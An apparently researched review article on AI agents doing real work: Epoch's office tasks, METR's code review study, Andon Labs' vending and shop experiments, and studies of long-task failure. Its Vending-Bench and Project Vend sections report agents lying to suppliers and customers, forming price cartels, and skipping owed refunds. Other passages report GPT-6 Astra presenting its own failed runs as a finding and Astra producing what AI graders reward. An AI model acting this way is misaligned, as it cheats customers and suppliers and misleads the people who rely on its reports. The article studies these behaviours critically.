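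The second task was a newsletter article on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Ho had already published his own version. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 the survey questions and results, and asked it to look at earlier posts for the style. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the questions and explained the results with unsupported claims. Ho then sent about forty comments in two rounds. Claude added graphs and links, but it could not position the text on the graphs correctly, and the article still contained many inaccuracies. Ho decided he would rather start from scratch.

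The third and most tedious task was moving a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's own website, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not copy the whole text at once and began copying it block by block. When Ho restarted it, it tried to read the article from screenshots. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, pasted the main text into Substack, but it added only some of the footnotes and made up their text. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent this draft to more than ten thousand subscribers.

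Ho also forecast when an agent would succeed at each task on its first try:

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the website | 10% | late 2027 |
| Writing the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publishing a finished article | 10% | mid-2028 |

He was most pessimistic about the article, although he finds writing one easier than building the website. His reasons were that AI companies can earn more from coding than from writing, and that improvements in writing are hard to measure.

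Ho's experiment is more a demonstration than a measurement, because he chose the tasks, ran the agents and judged the results himself. He also says he could have done a lot more to help the agents succeed, and some of his objections to the article were matters of taste. But invented footnotes and an economic model that gives the wrong growth rate are unusable no matter who judges them.

### Eleven tasks, and one that Epoch removed

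Epoch then expanded the exercise into the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

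Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the rubric but finished no task to Epoch's standard. Hong and colleagues thought Epoch could safely hand over a task only if a model scored 100% on it. The best models were strongest at coding and data analysis and weakest on tasks that required judgment. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

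In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on how much text those models could generate too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would presumably have been suspicious of so many empty runs, but someone who read only the write-up could easily miss the mistake.

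On a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crammed with information to communicate its point, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Much of a designer's work is deciding what to leave out, and the agent failed to do this even if every number on its chart was right.

Epoch had removed another chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually generate an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing the task makes sense if the aim is to track what agents still can't do, but it also helps explain why none of the agents' work on the remaining tasks met the standard. If the task had stayed in as a twelfth with full marks, the leaders' average would have been about 68%, and one task in twelve would have passed instead of none.

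In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Epoch AI published on 17 November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with those two models and four others. None met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The models may still have improved a lot without reaching that standard. Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1 on the Remote Labor Index, so it may well have come closer at Epoch too.

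Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, was much more impressed. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. When he asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, it worked out how to control the lights without public instructions and wrote six playable games on the first try.

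Epoch's and Mollick's verdicts can both be right. Mollick let the model choose which games to write, so any good games would do, whereas Epoch's staff needed work that fitted their purposes and house style. Mollick also finds areas where the model does much worse than people.

The gap between solving a problem and doing what someone asked for seems even wider in GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants. This is one writer's judgment, informed by other users' reactions, but it fits the pattern at Epoch.

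### How much eleven tasks can show

These trials have an advantage over most benchmarks because the judges know whether they would use the work, for example by putting a chart on their website or sending an article to subscribers. But they cover very few tasks. If the 11 tasks were a random sample of similar work, zero passes would be compatible with a true pass rate of up to 24% (at 95% confidence). The result is therefore consistent with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra succeeding on roughly one freelance project in five.

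The standard is also strict. Ho usually gets many comments on his own drafts, so a colleague's first attempt might need revision too. A new employee can ask what a chart is for and will know the house style after a few months, but the October test is more like a first day with nobody to ask. A capable person's score under the same conditions would be a useful comparison.

Ho knew he was judging an AI's work, which could have made him harsher on a possible replacement or more easily impressed by a machine. He found it "mindblowing" when ChatGPT managed to copy and paste the main text, though he would be unlikely to say that of a colleague who did the same. Tests like this are hard to run blind in a small organisation, where people would probably recognise each other's work.

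Epoch is also an unusual employer. Its staff know AI models well, which should help the agents, but they publish research for readers who will notice a bad chart or a wrong number. A company that only needs a rough summary for an internal meeting might accept work that Epoch would reject.

### When code passes its tests but not its reviewers

METR's study used more examples and hid who had written the work. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code. They work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which supply tasks for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent has to solve a real problem in a project's code and automated tests check whether it succeeded.

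The code came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores.

The maintainers also reviewed human solutions that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Some of the rejections therefore reflect strict or inconsistent reviewing, whoever wrote the code. The researchers adjusted the AI results to allow for this. If they simply divided by 68%, an adjusted rate of 50% means that the maintainers approved about 34% of the AI code. The adjusted comparison probably still favours the human code somewhat, because that code had presumably been reviewed and corrected before the projects accepted it. The 68% figure is also a reason to be careful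 with Epoch's threshold of 100%, since people may not always reach it.

The maintainers rejected code because it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, because it broke other parts of the program, or because it did not fix the original problem. METR attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors of this last kind, even though the code had passed its tests. A test can detect only the faults that its author thought to check for.

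The mix of problems changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found basic errors in its code more often. With Claude 4 Opus, the typical problem shifted from failing the tests to passing them with poor code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 did significantly worse than Anthropic's models.

METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the automated tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the evidence for this is weaker. If the difference is real, automated tests overstate both how good coding agents are and how fast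 they are improving.

None of these models is more recent than 2025, and newer ones probably do better. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, requires code to meet the standards of production software. On FrontierCode's hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3%, according to Anthropic figures repeated in Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. These scores are better evidence of progress than of how often a maintainer would accept ordinary code, because the tasks are unusually difficult and the figures come from Anthropic, which sells two of the models.

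De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, describes a similar shift in contributions to the terminal program he maintains. He estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the changes people now submit. He writes that over the past year AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right, though they may still need work before he can merge them. He sees only what people choose to send him.

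### What 65% of a rubric is worth

Developers accept most of the code that agents submit in everyday use. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) covers a study of 25,264 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that agents opened between May and July 2025. Developers merged about four in five. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's results, because the merge rate measures what an agent and a developer produce together, on jobs that developers chose to give to agents. In 78.9% of cases, a single developer both reviewed the agent's code and made changes to it. The study didn't follow the code after the merge, so it doesn't show how much of it caused trouble later.

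Whether this saves time depends on how long the checking and repairs take. Suppose a task takes a person H hours from scratch, checking the agent's attempt takes R hours, and repairing it takes F hours. Let p be the chance that the attempt is worth repairing at all; otherwise the person has to start again. On average, the work then takes R + pF + (1 − p)H hours, and using the agent saves time if

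R < p × (H − F)

If a report takes a person ten hours to write, and an agent's attempt takes two hours to check and four to repair, the agent saves time when more than one attempt in three is worth repairing. If checking takes four hours, more than two attempts in three must be worth repairing.

A rubric score of 65% gives none of these numbers. Repairing the other 35% could take much more than 35% of the original time. On the GATE website, Claude Code did a reasonable job of the pages that visitors see, but the simulation behind them, which Ho thought was perhaps the hardest part, produced wrong numbers. A rubric with many items about graphs and menus could have given the site a good score with most of the work still to do.

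Checking time also varies widely. A designer can reject a cluttered chart within seconds. Ho wrote about forty comments on Claude's article before he gave up on it, so he lost time by using the agent. The pilot experiment is more troublesome, because a supervisor would have to look at the individual runs to discover that many had returned nothing. A supervisor who trusted the summary might publish a false result.

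Using a second AI to check the work would be cheaper, but it is not yet reliable. The automated judge on the Remote Labor Index scored work far too high, and Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will value. People therefore still have to review the work, and the number of reviewers doesn't seem to grow with the amount of work. Help Net Security reports that even in small software teams with more than 30 agent pull requests in three months, most of those requests had a single reviewer.

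## Agents left to run a business or a project for weeks

In most of the tests so far, the run ends when the agent hands in its work, but an agent running a shop has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. Money spent on stock that nobody wants isn't available the next week, and a customer who got one discount will ask for another. Since 2025, Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, has put agents in charge of small businesses, first in a simulation and then in real offices, a shop and a café.

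### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with 12 slots and a fee of $2 a day. The agent has to find wholesalers with a search engine, order goods by email and decide on prices. A second agent stands in for a person on site, filling the machine and collecting the cash. Each action moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The agent can also wait until the next morning, when it learns what has sold. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

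GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real companies. It also gives each product a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, charging 10% above the reference price would cut sales by about 20%. The program then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the choice of products.

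None of these steps is difficult. The test is whether an agent keeps doing them sensibly for months of simulated time, during which it processes about 25 million tokens. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which counts cash, coins still in the machine and unsold stock at wholesale prices.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
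| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| One person | $844 | (one run only) | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Each model had five runs. The person played for five hours and reached day 67, while many of the agents' runs lasted longer. The person made about $5 per simulated day, compared with roughly $4 for o3-mini and roughly $14 for Sonnet, so o3-mini probably beat the person only because it ran longer.

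Sonnet's results varied very widely around its average. It increased its net worth in three of its five runs and failed to in the other two, so a single run would not have shown how inconsistent it was.

Much of the wealth was unsold stock. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than the original $500 in cash. In its most successful run, Sonnet kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low instead of restocking it with goods already in storage.

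### How the early runs collapsed

The collapses usually began on the delivery date a supplier had estimated by email. The agent tried to fill the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived, and got an error message. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent treated it as a crisis.

In its shortest run, Sonnet announced that the business had closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as theft. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then emailed the supplier daily with legal threats, shortening its deadline from 30 days to one second. After a similar mix-up, o3-mini began describing its actions in words instead of calling tools to carry them out, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Agents recovered in a few runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash had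 given up on its business, but it started selling again after noticing the date on an old email and realising that its goods had arrived.

Backlund and Petersson conclude that limited memory can't fully explain why the agents stopped selling. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, plus any notes they had kept. Across nine models, there was almost no correlation (0.167) between when this memory filled up and when sales stopped. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000. Nine averages are weak evidence, though, and controlled experiments are better at separating memory limits from the build-up of errors.

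### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the same kind of business with real goods. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with its customers, Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work for an hourly fee and also played the wholesaler without Claudius knowing.

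The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, even for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused to provide anything harmful. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where it was free, even after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

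The steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius sold for less than it had paid. An employee had jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and other people wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost.

Employees also persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. It offered 25% off to Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all of its customers. The discount was therefore close to a general price cut, and any product with a profit margin under 25% would sell at a loss. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius announced that it would stop issuing codes, but it was offering them again within days.

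The strangest failure began on 31 March, when Claudius referred to a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering goods. When employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which security explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It then returned to normal business. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered.

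Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a shop, but that better tools and instructions could probably fix many of the failures.

### Procedures and an AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase that tested those fixes. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older model. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, reminders, and a way to collect payment before ordering an item. Its stock list always showed what each item had cost. Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. It still had to go through a person to buy anything.

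Claudius gained a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and its weekly losses largely stopped. The Decoder called the shop profitable. Anthropic was a little more reserved, joking that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

Anthropic thinks the compulsory research was among the most useful changes. That is plausible, but its effect can't be separated from the effects of the newer models and better tools, because Anthropic kept changing the setup and had no unchanged shop for comparison. Customer behavior had also changed, as many employees had by then tired of pressing Claudius for discounts.

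Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. It rejected over a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and gave the remainder as $12,287.25, which was $63.55 too low. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects the shop made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

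Another agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, was more successful. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drinks.

### A newsroom, a shop and a café

In the second phase, Anthropic also gave the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tested the setups from both phases. According to Futurism, one agent ran a kiosk in the newsroom and another acted as chief executive. They started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. The business was similar to Anthropic's office shop, but its customers were trying to exploit it, so the result is better evidence about how well the agents resist manipulation than about how well they run an ordinary shop.

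Andon Labs has also run machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with total sales of more than $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine.

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with human staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna, the agent running Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, hired two full-time workers. At a café in Stockholm, the lead agent advertised for a barista, read applications, held phone interviews and made job offers. Andon Labs employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so their wages don't depend on the agent's judgment.

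Hiring went better than selling. At one point, Andon Market had taken in only $2,000 in revenue, enough to pay two full-time workers $25 an hour for a week. Backlund said Luna could do each part of the job but might lack some strategic ability needed to run a profitable shop.

A single shop can't establish whether that is true. A person selling candles, honey and a few books in San Francisco might also take in very little at first, and nobody ran such a shop for comparison. We also can't know how much of the result was due to the location, the products or luck. In simulation, Sonnet's results varied a lot across five runs with identical starting conditions. A real deployment does reveal problems that the designers of a simulation would not have thought of. One occurrence is enough to prove that a failure can happen, but measuring how often it happens requires repeated runs.

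### A simulated year

Andon Labs' second simulation, Vending-Bench 2, is better for comparing models. The agent again starts with $500 but must run its vending machine for a full simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists new difficulties, including dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the final money balance, averaged over five runs, so an agent gains nothing by filling its storage with goods.

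The highest averages have risen:

| Model | When it led | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | until February 2026 | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | 18% |

The first two figures come from *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, an article on the model's release, and the third from the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Claude Opus 4.7 held the record after Opus 4.6 and before Opus 5, presumably with an average between theirs.

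The $63,000 is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn in a year, not the result of a person playing the game. Epoch AI takes it as a sign that even the best models achieve only a small fraction of what a skilled person would. The one person who tried the first version, without preparation, made about $5 a day, while Opus 5 made about $29 a day in the second. The two versions differ too much for a proper comparison, but an ordinary beginner probably would not come close to $63,000 either.

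The balances also exaggerate the differences between models. Suppose a machine sells 40 items a day at $2.50 each. If the agent pays its supplier $2.00 per item, it earns $7,300 a year before fees. If it negotiates the price down to $1.50, it earns $14,600. One good negotiation early in the year doubles the score, even if the agent is no better at anything else. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded, so its newer simulation also measures separate parts of the work and how performance changes over time.

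Newer models have not always done better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 behaved more honestly than its predecessors but earned less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 also fell well short of Opus 4.7, however much reasoning it did. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing machines and can email, trade with and pay each other, Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Yet it had completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 on the Remote Labor Index, so being better at finishing commissioned projects evidently does not guarantee being better at running a business.

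### How the agents earned their money

Opus 4.6 made its record profit partly by deceiving suppliers about its purchase history and trying to coordinate prices with competitors. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

Andon Labs followed this up with other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to collude.

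It isn't clear that such tactics pay. Fable 5 lost in the Arena despite its proposals. In the Arena round of July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 pricing truces in that test, while GPT broke two and Kimi one. The winner was not entirely reliable either. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how it suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. (The same article gives $11,182 as Opus 5's result against these rivals, but that is its average when it ran a machine alone.)

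The agents might behave differently in a real business. When Fable 5 considered not paying money it owed customers, it reasoned that they were "part of the simulation anyway". Real suppliers and customers can also sue, complain or take their business elsewhere, whereas a simulation's final balance includes only the penalties its designers built in.

### Failures that tools fixed and failures that remained

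Better tools helped most when the agent had been missing information. Claudius largely stopped selling below cost once it could see what each item had cost and had to do research before quoting a price. Stricter instructions also ended its overnight conversations with Cash.

The collapses of early 2025 have probably become rarer, because Opus 4.6 could hardly have averaged $8,000 if most of its runs had collapsed in the first few weeks. But that average doesn't rule out an occasional collapse, since four runs that end with $10,000 and one that ends with nothing also average $8,000.

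Giving in to customers was harder to fix. In the second phase of Project Vend, an engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of January onions. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract for 400 pounds when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company supported their choice. Claudius believed this and eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected chief executive. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

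People had to step in each time, so the shop's profits don't show that agents could have run it alone. Adding a supervising agent, Cash, did not solve the problem, because it favored the onion contract as much as Claudius did. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful leads them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

The newest models in the simulation have the opposite fault. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still finished first. At one point Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning that leaving refund requests unanswered would save money and tokens, and that it saw no clear penalty for doing so. This doesn't establish that newer models have learned to resist pressure. Claudius was an older model, and its persistent colleagues had months to find its weak points, while the customers in the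 simulation only send emails. Opus 5 might still give away merchandise if people pressed it the way they pressed Claudius.

False statements have persisted too, but some now serve a purpose. As far as anyone can tell, the early agents were sincere when they wrongly reported that goods had arrived or that money had vanished. Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't, and Opus 5 invented rival offers to get better prices from suppliers. An accurate stock list can correct a mistaken belief, but it won't stop an agent from making a profitable false claim. An owner would have to check the accounts and emails instead of relying on the agent's reports.

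Agents also still lose sight of a task's purpose, even when they remember the task. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona, the agent that runs the café. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes, which keep longer but are unsuitable for fresh sandwiches. The baristas recognised the mistakes at once, but the goods had already arrived, and the staff put them on a shelf for customers to see.

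## Controlled experiments on why long tasks fail

In a real shop or café, several things can go wrong at once. When Mona ordered eggs for a café with no stove, it may have forgotten about the stove, never checked, or planned badly, and nobody can rerun the week to find out which. An experiment can separate such causes by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. Researchers have proposed that agents fail at long tasks because errors build up over many steps, and because agents don't learn on the job, guess instead of asking for missing information, and don't check their finished work.

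### Making short tasks longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, lengthened short tasks that agents could already do. They measure length by the fewest actions needed to complete the task, so an eight-click purchase is still a short task even if an agent takes 50 clicks. To lengthen a task, they inserted steps that the agent can't skip, such as a permission check before it changes a file, or joined several tasks into one. On a shopping site, for example, the agent might have to find out what customers think of a brush and then look up the totals of two earlier orders.

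They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, a command line, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms, for a total of 3,132 runs. In general, success fell gradually at first and then collapsed. The collapse came early on websites and later on the command line and in databases. It was steepest for the robot arms, which had to move coloured cubes:

| | Shortest tasks | Second length | Third length | Longest tasks |
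|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

(Every rate is a multiple of 1/27, which would fit nine tasks tried three times each, so the exact figures are rough.)

GPT-5-mini's drop from 93% to 41% is too steep for a constant error rate. If every step had the same chance of failure, the second length would have to be about twelve times the first to cause that drop. With three cubes on the table, it was surely far less than that.

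A more likely explanation is that longer tasks allow mistakes that short ones don't. In one failed run, the arm picks up a cube and then reaches for another without putting the first one down, which can't happen when there is only one cube to move. The agent also had to write its whole plan in advance, without seeing where the cubes ended up, so it couldn't recover from mistakes. Office agents can usually see the result of each action, so their success probably falls less steeply as tasks get longer.

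On websites and the command line, part of the drop may come from how Wang and colleagues chose the short tasks. They kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had passed in a first run. It presumably passed some by luck, so it would have done worse on a second run even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

### The types of mistake

An AI model then sorted the 1,995 failed runs into seven types. Planning errors were the most common, accounting for 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. In one case, an agent that was supposed to display a list of customers tried to export it instead. GPT-5-mini ran out of memory in 18% of its failed runs, compared with 2% for Claude. Claude more often missed a change in its surroundings (33%) or misunderstood the instructions (17%).

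Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but they break down failures by setting and by model, not by task length, so their published data don't show this shift. It is still plausible, especially for memory, since a short run rarely fills an agent's memory. They also name forgetting earlier instructions as a main bottleneck, although forgetting and false assumptions together account for only 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's. One chart attributes the same runs to two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

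Almost none of the failures are labeled as accumulated errors (0.1% on the command line and none elsewhere). Mistakes may build up more often than this suggests, because the labels record the nearest cause at the point where a run goes wrong. If a bad plan causes trouble twenty steps later, the run counts as a planning error. The labeling is also somewhat subjective. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two experts scored 0.61 on a sample of 40 runs. The AI model scored 0.84 with one expert, so its labels may reflect one person's way of classifying failures.

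In one of the few examples that carry the label, an agent has to report the total of a cancelled order. It finds the total, $365.42, and could report it in one action. Instead, it decides to open the video games page first, then keeps going back and forth until it reaches its limit of 60 steps.

Some other examples look more like faults in the test. In three of the command-line runs, the agent suddenly drops its task and counts the files in the system folder /etc, and in two it gives that number as its answer. Such a specific error may well come from something in the runs' shared instructions, in which case a better scaffold could prevent it.

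Wang and colleagues doubt that better models alone will solve the problem, partly because the performance gap between the two models they tested shrank on the longest tasks. But the gap has to shrink when both models fail at almost everything. They recommend scaffolds that check the plan during the run and restate earlier constraints to the agent, but they didn't test any.

### Near misses and time limits

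*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models on 46 long command-line jobs, with a 90-minute limit per job and the same scaffold for all but one model. In many jobs the agent has to repair a broken program, such as one that detects floods in satellite pictures. Hidden tests run the repaired program on harder inputs, with missing values or rotated images. Each job has several graded parts, and the score is their weighted average, from 0 to 1.

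Grok 4.5 did best, with a perfect score on 19.6% of jobs, at least 0.95 on 28.3%, and an average of 0.51. Across all models, only 3.2% of runs were perfect and 6.4% reached 0.95. These rates are low partly because the team adjusted the jobs until they were difficult for another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The partial scores show that small slips near the end explain part of the low success rate, but most runs fell well short of completing the task. Of the 782 runs, 50 reached 0.95, another 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95, and 241 scored less than 0.05. Fixing the remaining faults in all 90 near misses would have raised the success rate from 6.4% to about 18%.

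Of the 660 failed runs that Li and colleagues classified, 518 ended at the time limit while the agent was still working. They conclude that the main constraint is managing a long job within its time budget. But these runs were not close to success, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model, and Li and colleagues report no runs of the same jobs with a longer limit. More time alone would probably not help a weak model much, since Tencent's Hy3 averaged 176 minutes per job, nearly twice the stated limit, and still passed only one.

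A better model can help a great deal, as a comparison of successive versions shows:

| Models, from older to newer | Jobs with a score of at least 0.95 (of 46) |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, Grok 4.5 | 0, 13 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1, 7, 7 |
| Kimi K2.6, Kimi K2.7 Code | 0, 3 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus, Qwen3.7 Max | 1, 2 |
| GLM 5.1, GLM 5.2 | 2, 1 |

With only one run per job, the small differences could easily be chance. The rise for Grok is too large to be chance, and the rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 probably is too. The newer models also needed fewer rounds of commands per job. GPT-5.5 averaged 208, compared with 302 for GPT-5.4, and Grok 4.5 averaged 197, compared with 331 for Grok 4.20. This is consistent with the newer models making fewer mistakes. Failure on long tasks is therefore at least partly a weakness that shrinks with better models, though GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.5.

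### Learning from earlier attempts

People usually get better at a job by repeating it. The agents in these tests can't learn in quite the same way, because the model stays fixed while it works. They can only write notes or instructions for themselves to read later, and how this works depends largely on the scaffold.

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. Because the game stays the same, better results in later attempts would be good evidence of learning. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported little evidence of learning so far. One board game may be a poor guide to office work, but learning should be easier to detect in a repeated game than in a job where every assignment is different.

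The *Continual Learning Exam* uses different assignments within the same job. In one task, the agent works for a team that built a chip around an old version of a processor design. It first has to list the later bug fixes that affect the chip. In the following assignments, it uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, patch the design, check its security, and write a notice for customers. Agents kept their notes through all 120 tasks.

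Claude Opus 5's results don't clearly show that it learned as it went along. When it could revise failed work once, it passed 86% of the first assignments, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the later ones it reached. By the last assignment, only tasks it had handled well so far were left, which should have raised its pass rate.

But the assignments also got longer. The average checklist grew from 19 items to 37, and the agent had to satisfy every one. An agent with an independent 99% chance of meeting each item would pass 83% of assignments with 19 items and 69% of those with 37. A small, constant error rate would therefore produce a drop much like Opus 5's, even if the agent neither learned nor forgot anything. Opus 5 may also have learned, but the longer checklists cancelled out the benefit.

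The automated grader could have caused some of the failures. It disagreed with people on about 3% of checklist items, and tests that require every item to pass are very sensitive to grading errors. If the errors were independent and all went against the agent, the grader would reject more than half of faultless submissions on an average checklist of 27 items. The real effect must be much smaller, since Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments.

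Measuring learning properly would require comparing an agent that keeps its notes with the same agent when its notes are wiped before each task. *Continual Learning Exam* describes this comparison but doesn't report one. Its test also lets an agent start partway through a task with the necessary files supplied, so researchers could compare a fresh agent on the fourth assignment with one that had done the first three.

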